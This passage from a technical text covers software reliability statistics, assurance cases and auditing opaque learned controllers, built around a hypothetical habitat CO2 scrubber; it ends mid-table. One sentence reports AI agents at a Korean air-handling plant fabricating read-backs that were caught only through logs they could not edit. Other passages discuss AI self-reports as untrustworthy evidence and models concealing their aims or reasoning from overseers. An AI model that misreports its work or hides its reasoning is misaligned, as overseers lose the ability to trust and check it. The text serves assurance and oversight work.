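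IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how often they may fail dangerously. These are the bands for functions that work continuously, with the clean record needed to show that a function is just inside each one:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
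| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

For functions that rarely have to act, the standard limits failures per demand instead. SIL 4 then means less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and showing this takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate reliability that high.

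### The case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 argue that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even if one critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met this requirement, the fleet would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

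In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait would be over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing bugs does not make it practical to demonstrate the required reliability through testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which fixing successive bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and each fix improves the program less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, testers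 ran a command system almost 12 times as long, but its average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix may also introduce a new bug, so a cautious assessor counts failure-free hours only from the last fix.

Running several versions of a program and taking a vote does not solve the problem either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be about 300 times too low.

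Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers should, where they can, design a plant so that its safety does not depend on such extremely reliable software. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set a universal limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They were also astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability to expect from software built to a given SIL by the recommended practices.

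### More units and faster tests

The simplest way to accumulate operating hours quickly is to run many units at once. If 100,000 people wear the same insulin pump, they accumulate 30 million hours in less than two weeks. These hours can be added together because every pump runs the same program and so has the same bugs. But patients have to wear the pumps before the evidence exists, and the approach won't work for habitats, which nobody will build in such numbers.

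Adding up hours also hides slow failures, because this treats the failure rate as constant. If 14,000 cabins each ran for three months under the rule that starts the scrubber at 2.5 mmHg, they would accumulate 30 million hours. If every sensor drifted by 0.05 mmHg a week and was not recalibrated, no cabin would exceed its limit during the test, but all of them would within a year.

Simulation helps more in the cabin than in an aircraft. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can cover a slow system quickly if a computer runs each test much faster than real time. Flight controls respond ten or more times a second, which leaves little room to speed up the tests. The cabin's controller decides only every 15 minutes, so 30 million hours contain 120 million decisions. At a tenth of a second per decision, one computer could simulate them all in about 20 weeks.

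This would be good evidence about the program but none about the scrubber. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that when computing is cheap, the main doubts are about the simulator and the *oracle*, the means of judging whether each result is correct. If the crew think there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something dangerous, no number of simulated hours can make them more than 99% confident.

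*Rare-event simulation* saves time by making dangerous situations common in the simulator and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose the whole crew exercises together on one day in 1,000, and the scrubber fails on one day in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide on one day in a million. Testers can simulate 1,000 such days directly. If the air goes bad on 20 of them, the estimated risk from this combination is 0.02 × 0.000001, or two in a hundred million per day. An ordinary simulation would take an average of 50 million simulated days to produce one such failure. But the estimate depends on the figure of one in a million, and it will be too low if heavy exercise overloads scrubbers, because the two events will then coincide more often.

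### Adding prior evidence

Assessors know something about how a controller was built before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express that knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. However, a convenient but unjustified prior can produce almost any conclusion.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then finds the worst result that any prior compatible with those probabilities would give.

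For example, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system contains no faults and wants to know whether it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, the other 30% of the probability belongs to systems that fail just slightly more often than that. If the tests are independent, the assessor's confidence after n successful demands is at least

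0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 21,000 demands, compared with 30,000 for the 3/n bound. The saving depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Initial confidence that there are no faults | Successful demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 70% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how easily the prior can determine the whole result. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a developer's record justifies. If all of the last n products succeeded and nothing else is known, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten. Even that figure assumes somebody has established that all ten succeeded, which hardly anybody has done for extreme reliability.

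The formula also assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. For example, most of the cabin controller's checks on a quiet day repeat the same few situations.

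A mathematical proof is another source of prior confidence, and testers then need to check only its premises, such as the sensor's error and the scrubber's removal rate. The 3/n bound still applies to those tests. If 300 sensor checks all fall within the stated error, the crew can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such checks would fall outside it.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

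Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to combine a test result with confidence in a proof by multiplying two modest numbers. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it free of faults. The plant also has a much simpler hard-wired protection system, and either system can shut down the reactor.

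The complex channel fails on a given demand with some probability, say 0.001. The simple channel is either *perfect*, which means that it will never fail dangerously because of a design fault, or it isn't. Suppose the chance that it is imperfect is 0.01. If it is perfect, the whole system works. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex channel does. The system therefore fails with probability at most

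0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs is not safe. Multiplying is safe here because the second number is the probability that the simple channel has a fault at all, which doesn't depend on how difficult a particular demand is.

Testing the whole system to one failure in 100,000 demands would take about 300,000 successful demands, but testing the complex channel to one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000. The saving comes with several assumptions:

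- Either channel can make the plant safe without the other, and the two share almost no equipment.
- The tests of the complex channel present demands as often as they occur in real use, and the oracle judges the results correctly.
- "Perfect" covers the requirements as well as the code. A program that correctly implements the wrong limit is not perfect.
- Hardware breakdowns are left for a separate calculation.
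- An assessor's doubts about one channel do not affect the assessment of the other.

The last assumption is doubtful. If the complex channel fails a test because its designers misunderstood the plant, the assessor should also worry about the simple channel. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that could make both channels fail, so the bound becomes C plus the product. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the total to 0.00002.

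In the cabin, the complex channel might be a diagnostic program that starts the backup scrubber when it predicts a problem, and the simple channel might be the monitor that starts the scrubber at a reading of 3.35 mmHg. Both channels depend on the same scrubber, so if it fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, the system's failure probability is about 0.001, no better than what the crew had with the diagnostic program alone.

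The figure of 0.01 is also a judgement. By the 3/n rule, supporting it with statistics would take about 300 comparable channels, all known to be perfect. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### What goes wrong with learned controllers

All these calculations apply only if the program stays fixed, the operating conditions resemble those of the test, and someone reliably counts the failures. Each of these conditions is doubtful for learned controllers.

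Manufacturers update controllers, which limits the operating hours each version can accumulate. 10,000 pumps would take about four months to accumulate 30 million hours. If the maker retrains the controller every month, no version accumulates more than 7.3 million, and the lowest upper limit those hours can support for its failure rate is about four failures in ten million hours. Engineers can read a change to a written rule and may be able to show that everything else works as before, whereas retraining can alter every weight in a network. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that each update, retraining or new tool can invalidate earlier evidence.

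Operating hours from before a change in conditions may still be useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars that move to new operating conditions. It combines the earlier record with weighted evidence from after the change, so the assessor needs less new driving. The method requires some reason, such as weather and traffic statistics, to think the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones.

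Without such a reason, the bound may not hold when conditions change. Suppose the crew exercised together during one hour in 1,000 of the test but do so during one hour in ten of the mission. If the controller fails only in those hours, its failure rate on the mission could be 100 times the 3/n limit. Engineers can often work out how a simple rule will behave during exercise, but for a neural network they may have no evidence beyond the few hours they tested.

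The count of failures can be wrong too. Under the cabin's original rule, a sensor that reads 1.2 mmHg too low lets the true level reach 4.2 about nine times a day. If testers score the controller from that sensor's log, they will record a year of perfect operation in which the air exceeded the limit some 3,300 times. More generally, if the scoring catches only a fraction d of the failures, a clean record supports a limit of

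3 / (nd)

If the scoring detects only a tenth of failures (d = 0.1), the test has to run ten times as long, and if it detects none, as in this case, the test shows nothing. Testers can estimate d by deliberately causing failures and checking how many the scoring detects, preferably with an instrument the controller doesn't use.

### Recent statistical guarantees

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) counts how often a learned controller breaks its limits in validation scenarios, and requires that nobody has used those scenarios to design or adjust it. Developers who test several candidates must also divide the permitted chance of error among them. If 20 controllers all fall just short of the requirement, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To bring that down to 5%, each controller needs a clean record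 about twice as long, because the upper bound on its failure rate after n trials without a failure becomes about 6/n instead of 3/n. For robots that help improve their own successors, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) likewise rules out using the results that guided an improvement as its final test.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) points out that conventional methods withhold some data from training, which makes the controller worse when data are scarce. It offers a way to use all the data both to design the controller and to provide guarantees about it.

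*Conformal prediction* is one of those conventional methods, and it makes few assumptions. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), testers run the controller many times and score each run by how close it came to breaking the safety limits. If 99 test runs all stayed within the limits, the next run has at most a 1% chance of scoring worse than the worst of them. Testers don't need to know how the starting conditions and disturbances are distributed, but the next run must come from the same distribution as the tests. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of test runs that might have occurred, which is why 99 runs are enough here, while the 3/n bound would require about 300.

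The probabilities in such studies are far from those in IEC 61508. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested three learned controllers that steer a simulated robot to a goal, with a simple filter on their actions. The researchers chose 256 starting points in advance and kept them separate from those used in development. The test certified a better than even chance that the robot would avoid every hazard until it reached the goal or completed 500 steps. The certificate covers only those starting points and does not cover what happens after the robot reaches its goal.

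## Assurance cases

An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It sets out the reasoning for deciding whether a proof, a backup and a clean test record together make the cabin safe enough to live in. Engineers write it down so that people who didn't build the system can look for mistakes in it.

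*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Standards for cars, railway electronics and radioactive waste now recommend safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit one, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) says that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

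### The parts of a case

- A **claim** is a statement about the system that is either true or false.
- **Evidence** is something people can inspect, such as a test record, a proof or a calibration certificate.
- An **argument** is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.
- **Context** describes the setting and defines the terms.
- An **assumption** is a statement that the case relies on without proving it.

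The argument, which links the evidence to the claim, is the easiest part of an assurance case to leave out. Suppose a carbon dioxide sensor read within 0.1 mmHg of a test gas on Monday, and the claim is that its error will stay within 0.3 mmHg for four weeks. The test record covers only Monday, so the argument has to state that the sensor drifts by at most 0.05 mmHg a week, which adds at most 0.2 mmHg to the initial error over four weeks. A reviewer can then ask how the drift rate is known. Feakins and colleagues found the argument missing from a published case for an AI system, which put evidence directly under the claim that the system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

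Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation for assurance cases, shows a case as a tree. Each claim, or goal, goes in a rectangle, with the main claim at the top. Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, which explains how several smaller claims support the larger one. Each finished branch ends in a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link a claim to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is unfinished.

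### A case for the habitat

Suppose the cabin's controller runs the scrubber whenever the median reading of three wall sensors is 2.5 mmHg or more. A separate monitor starts the backup scrubber when a fourth sensor reads 3.35 mmHg. The top claim is that carbon dioxide will stay at or below 4 mmHg throughout a one-year mission.

The context is a sealed cabin of 100 cubic metres holding four people, and the medical reasons for choosing 4 mmHg. The main assumption is that the crew's output stays at 0.7 mmHg an hour, which rules out hard exercise. The strategy is to argue that the controller normally keeps the level low, and that the backup or the crew will act in time if it doesn't.

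| Sub-claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **State known:** the readings are within 0.3 mmHg of the true level | Monthly test-gas records, airflow measurements | The crew tested every sensor with the same bottle of gas |
| **Controller bounded:** with correct readings and a working scrubber, the level stays at or below 2.975 mmHg | The two-case proof, tests of the installed program | The proof is about the rule, and a crashed computer doesn't follow the rule |
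| **Backup works:** if the controller or main scrubber fails, the backup starts in time | The calculation behind 3.35 mmHg, 12 monthly starts without a failure | All four sensors draw their power from one supply |
| **People can intervene:** the crew can restore clean air if the automatic systems fail | Night drills, a handheld meter, a spare scrubber | The alarm that wakes the crew depends on the monitor's sensor |

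The last column lists *defeaters*, which are stated reasons for doubting a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. For example, astronauts need exercise, so the assumption about the crew's output probably won't hold for a year. An *undermining* defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, as the single gas bottle does. An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason why the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound, as with the crashed computer.

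Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), they can answer a rebutting defeater with a new sub-claim that denies it. Here the sub-claim might be "the crew never exercise hard in the cabin", which would need its own evidence. The defeater about the gas bottle is easier to answer, since the crew can repeat the test with a bottle from another maker.

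Some doubts are about how much the evidence can show. Twelve starts without a failure support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the backup fails on fewer than about 22% of attempts. A stronger claim would require many more starts, or good reasons to expect better from this type of machine.

### When the shared supply is a real fault

The engineers investigate the shared power supply by lowering its voltage. They find that at low voltage none of the four sensors can signal a value above 2.4 mmHg, so the defeater is upheld.

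If the voltage drops during the mission, the readings rise normally to 2.4 and stay there. The controller never receives a reading of 2.5, so it leaves the scrubber off, and the monitor never receives 3.35. The true level passes 4 mmHg 2 hours and 17 minutes after it passed 2.4.

This one fault defeats three of the four sub-claims. The readings are wrong, so the state isn't known. The backup doesn't start, because the monitor gets the same false reading as the controller. The crew can't be relied on either, because the alarm stays silent and they won't check a handheld meter while asleep. The sub-claim about the controller is still true, but it applies only when the readings are correct. In a GSN diagram, reviewers would mark the affected links as defeated and follow the arrows up to the top claim, which no longer has enough support.

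All the evidence for these claims is still accurate. The sensors passed their gas tests, and the backup started 12 times. The mistake was to infer from those results that the protection was independent.

The engineers can repair the case by giving the monitor's sensor its own battery and having the monitor start the backup if that battery runs low. They then repeat the voltage test and add the result as evidence. They also have to limit the first sub-claim to the accuracy of the monitor's sensor, because the wall sensors can still fail together.

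Keeping the shared supply and adding a timer would be cheaper. In normal use the scrubber is never off for more than 75 minutes, so the timer could act after that. But by then the level may have reached 3.675 mmHg, and it would rise to 4.025 mmHg during the half hour the backup takes to start. The timer therefore has to start the main scrubber, which works immediately, so the timer protects the crew only if that scrubber isn't broken too.

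*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in an assurance case for small drones. The drones avoid other aircraft by combining radio signals, radar and a camera, and the case treated this combination as redundancy. But when the sensors are miscalibrated, combining them can amplify their shared errors.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without the reasoning behind them. They propose a standard card with six headings: what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how people have dealt with it. The card also records the defeater's status, such as open, mitigated or residual. They complain that many defeaters in the literature amount to "unless it doesn't work". Having to fill in the trigger and the affected part makes such entries harder to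 write.

The form can't ensure that an answer is adequate. The drone card proposes keeping the camera from pointing near the sun. This should help with glare, one of the conditions that trigger the fault, but it does nothing about the miscalibration described in the card's rationale. Still, the card makes the mismatch easy to see, and it leaves the defeater open. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards themselves on two main examples and have not yet tested them with other users.

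### Why multiplying probabilities misleads

Managers often want a single number for how much confidence a case deserves. The obvious method is to estimate the probability that each sub-claim is true and multiply the probabilities. If each of the cabin's four sub-claims has a probability of 95%, the product is about 81%.

That figure is correct only if the doubts are independent. If all four doubts had the same cause, the top claim would be 95% likely, and if no two of them could be true together, it would be 80%. Multiplying also gives detailed cases lower figures. A case split into 100 claims at 99% each comes out at 37%, though it may well be more careful than a case with fewer claims.

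Multiplying doubts is more misleading when two parts back each other up, as with sensors that share a cause of failure. If the doubt is 10% about the controller and 10% about the monitor, multiplying them gives 1%, but a shared power supply could raise the real figure to 10%. The calculation also leaves out problems that nobody has thought of.

Counting defeaters avoids multiplication but creates other problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes *Baconian probability*, which records how many of the known defeaters an assurance case's authors have resolved, so 7|9 means seven out of nine. Nobody has defined how much more confidence 8|9 deserves, and the count gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one. Authors could raise the score from 7|9 to 97|99 by adding and resolving 90 easy defeaters. Gohar and colleagues call such manipulation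 "defeater hacking" and warn that their cards can't prevent it.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes settling the logic before assigning probabilities. The sub-claims should imply the claim above them almost as strictly as the steps of a proof imply its conclusion. Where they don't, a side-claim fills the gap. In the cabin, "the controller and monitor each protect the crew" supports "both are unlikely to fail together" only with the side-claim that they share no important parts. If that side-claim had been written down, someone would probably have traced the power cables to check it.

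The next step is to weigh the evidence by asking how well it separates the claim from its opposite. One measure of this is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. Let C be the claim that a wall sensor is accurate to 0.3 mmHg. A month of normal-looking readings is about as likely from a sensor with a steady offset, so the ratio is about 1, its logarithm is about 0, and the log adds nothing. A correct reading in test gas might have a probability of 99% from an accurate sensor and 5% from an inaccurate one. The ratio is then about 20, so one gas test is worth more than the whole month's log.

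The case's developers then look for defeaters, if necessary by building a counter-case for the opposite conclusion. They must remove each one or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. They aim for practical *indefeasibility*, which means searching so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

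Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered the method for the most capable AI models. They say that other probabilistic methods either assume that the argument is sound or try to test its soundness with the same probabilities, which are poorly suited to that task. They recommend Assurance 2.0's own probability estimates only where a rough figure is enough. That seems right, because the 99% and 5% in the example above are themselves judgements.

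### AMLAS and SACE

Neither GSN nor Assurance 2.0 specifies what evidence a learned controller needs, but two methods published by the University of York do. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers the learned component, and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system around it.

AMLAS has six stages, each with a list of required documents and a GSN pattern for the matching part of the case. If a neural network ran the cabin's scrubber, the developers would have to:

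1. define the network's role in the safety of the cabin
2. turn the cabin's safety requirements into requirements on the network, such as "command the scrubber on for every reading of 2.5 mmHg or more"
3. show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, including enough data from exercise and worn scrubbers
4. justify the choice of model and the way they trained it
5. verify the network with data that the training team has not seen
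6. show that it still meets its requirements once installed, with real sensors and real delays

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage, iterative method for systems that make decisions without direct human control in complex but known surroundings. Developers first define the operating context, then identify hazardous scenarios and design a way of operating that stays safe in them. They then derive requirements, check the design, deal with hazardous failures and verify the result. One stage covers what happens when the system leaves the conditions its designers planned for. For the cabin, developers would have to show what the controller does when six people shelter there instead of four.

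These methods specify which documents developers should produce, and a reviewer can quickly see if one is missing. They can't establish whether the data are complete. The restriction to "known" surroundings is also serious for a language-model agent that has to respond to whatever the crew write to it.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. An independent review for the British government, led by the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in October 2009, concluded that escaping fuel had most probably reached a very hot air pipe in a compartment at the base of the right wing.

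BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The danger dated from design changes made decades earlier, and the safety case was meant to find dangers of this kind. It listed the risk of a fire in that compartment but rated it as improbable.

Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and let its customer believe the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without properly reading the reports, and the ministry's team did not check it adequately either. People generally believed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

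Anyone could have caught this by counting the open hazards, without an advanced theory of confidence. Each open hazard is an unfinished branch of the argument, so the case didn't support its conclusion. The independent adviser's failure is more worrying. The arrangement provided for outside review, which failed because the reviewers didn't do the work.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written by the people who know the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to change their authors' attitude. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them. An influential paper on AI safety has since recommended reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticise this recommendation, partly because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases.

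### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight had run the experiment on separately written programs, argued in 2011 that the method encourages such failures. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*. She argued that safety engineers should instead start from the system's hazards and try to show how it could be unsafe. She also complained that most papers on safety cases explain how to write them and very few examine whether they work.

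Supporters of safety cases have largely accepted the point about bias and changed the method. Assurance 2.0 requires a search for defeaters, and GSN now has symbols for challenges to an argument. These changes help only if somebody wants the challenges to succeed. Authors who can't sell their product until the case is accepted have a strong incentive to choose objections they can answer, so people with no stake in the launch should also look for defeaters.

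Another reply is that Leveson's criticism applies to cases written at the end of a project. Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper case begins with the first hazard analysis and continues until the system is retired, so that it influences the design. They use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made.

On these grounds they criticise recent safety cases for frontier AI, which mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. They note that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested. Their own outline covers two hazards, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that conceals its aims, and lists controls before, during and after release. The outline is only an illustration and doesn't show that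 the evidence for those controls would be strong enough.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They presented the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits, and much of it was experience and opinion. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since 1992, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Reported oil and gas leaks later fell, but equipment, inspection and management changed in the same years, and there was no comparison group.

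Researchers could probably test whether assurance cases help by planting known hazards in a design and comparing how many different teams find when they write a case and when they don't. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, the best argument for assurance cases is that they make reasoning visible, which helps only the people who read them.

### Evidence from the controller itself

Computers produce much of a modern assurance case, and some of it may come from the controller under review. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents in cybersecurity. An AI system may produce or organise evidence, but its statement that something is safe is not sufficient evidence that it is. A log is evidence of the events it records, but not of the intent behind them or of anything it leaves out.

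Applied to the cabin, this gives different answers for different records:

| Record from the controller | What it can support | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Command log | "The controller issued these commands" | Storage that the controller can't edit |
| The message "scrubber working" | Nothing about the scrubber by itself | Measurements of fan power and of the air |
| "I am 99% sure" | An estimate of reliability | A comparison of many such statements with what really happened |
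| A mathematical proof | The theorem | A separate proof checker, and people who read the definitions |
| Tests that it wrote and passed | The behaviour those tests cover | Someone else to decide whether they cover enough |

A self-assessment gives a checker nothing to examine, unlike a proof, which can be checked step by step no matter who wrote it. Agents at the Korean air-handling plant fabricated read-backs, and this was discovered only because other software kept the log.

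The crew can still act on a self-report that would be worthless as evidence in the assurance case. If the controller reports that its scrubber has failed, they should check it immediately, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes of their time. The absence of such reports doesn't show that the scrubber is working.

Dykstra calls evidence "decoupled" when the mechanism that checks a claim is independent of the process that produced it. People can check an agent's work with tests that existed beforehand, keep the logs and approval rules out of its control, or assign an independent reviewer to try to refute its claims. The separation doesn't have to be perfect, but it should be stronger where the consequences are worse. Using two models with the same prompts, tools and data repeats the work but adds little independence.

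Evidence also goes out of date. Dykstra gives the example of a software update that closes a security hole in an insulin delivery system. Tests may show that the hole is gone without showing how the new version behaves when the glucose sensor is noisy or the connection drops. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that many systems rely on a language model that another company owns and may change without notice.

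Dykstra therefore suggests measuring how long an organisation takes to notice that earlier evidence no longer applies. In the cabin, an auditor could install a different type of sensor and time how long it takes somebody to mark "state known" as unsupported. If that takes two months, the crew have relied on an unsupported claim for two months. The paper is conceptual and reports no such trials.

### Language models as reviewers

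Reviewing hundreds of pages is slow, so Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the assurance cases for a pain-relief pump, a lane-keeping system, part of a self-driving car and a messaging server. The models judged each case by four criteria: whether the argument was understandable, properly formed, clearly expressed and convincing. The researchers used three styles of prompt and ran each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt style five times, producing 960 reviews.

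The models gave the assurance cases middling marks on average but disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and were mostly negative, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A mark from any one of these models is therefore weak evidence of a case's quality.

The written comments were better. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's case contained the claim "overinfusion is mitigated" with no support, and suggested suitable tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but wrongly reported the same gap under a second claim with the same label, which did have evidence. All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist, and all missed some unfinished claims. With simple prompts, most of their suggestions were too general to be of much use.

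Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. Even the favourable results are uncertain, because there was no agreed list of real faults to compare them with, and one co-author scored all 960 reviews. Newer models may do better, but this study can't show that.

It is surprising that a language model would overlook an unfinished claim, since a short ordinary program can list every claim that lacks support. A language model seems more useful for suggesting defeaters, because a reviewer can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, and a good one may reveal that supposedly independent components share a power supply. It should not be the only reviewer, especially if the controller under review is a similar model.

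### Who accepts a case

The organisation that builds a system normally prepares the assurance case and reviews it first. A separate authority then accepts the case if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or the evidence. The authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its designers do. Yu and colleagues note that these reviewers may spend so much effort working out what the argument is that they comment mainly on its presentation.

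Accepting a case also means accepting the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named "risk owner" must decide whether to tolerate that risk or spend more on reducing it. British law generally requires people to reduce risks until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Frontier AI has no comparable body of industry standards, and developers' commitments are largely voluntary.

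In the habitat, the risk owner would probably be a manager at the space agency, which may also have paid for the controller and be under pressure to launch. An outside body should therefore review the case before the manager signs it. The crew should receive a short version that lists the assumptions they have to keep true, such as the exercise rule, and the doubts the manager has accepted on their behalf.

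Aviation authorities rely more on agreed development processes, with stricter requirements where a failure would be more serious. The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. It was still a draft in 2025 after several delays, but a final edition may have been published since.

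The drafts apply to aircraft and ground equipment, such as air traffic control systems. They cover the requirements for a learned component, its data, its training and verification, and its integration into the larger system. The first edition focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service. Such models would include a neural network with fixed weights that switches a scrubber, but not a controller that retrains itself during the mission.

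## Auditing a controller whose workings are opaque

An authority responsible for accepting a neural network or language-model agent as a controller usually can't tell how the controller reaches its decisions. The authority can still order an audit, in which someone who did not build the controller examines its program and records. What the auditor can establish depends on why the controller is opaque and how much of it the owner lets them see.

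### Three causes of opacity

A controller is opaque to people who can't work out why it gives a particular command. One cause is secrecy. The cabin's rule, "run the scrubber at 2.5 mmHg or more", would be opaque if its maker sealed the controller and refused to disclose the rule, though a single page of documentation would be enough to explain it.

Opacity caused by complexity is harder to remove. Anyone can download the weights of GLM-5.2, one of the agents at the Korean air-handling plant, but there are far too many for anyone to trace how they work together.

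The third cause is computation that has no human-readable form. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which leaves a record of at least part of their computation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation can happen without any text. The safety experts it consulted worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Even full disclosure would not help then unless someone found a way to translate the computation and showed that the translation was accurate.

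### What each kind of access can show

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could establish about the cabin's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | That it gave a wrong command or a false report in a particular case |
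| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | How close it came to giving a different answer |
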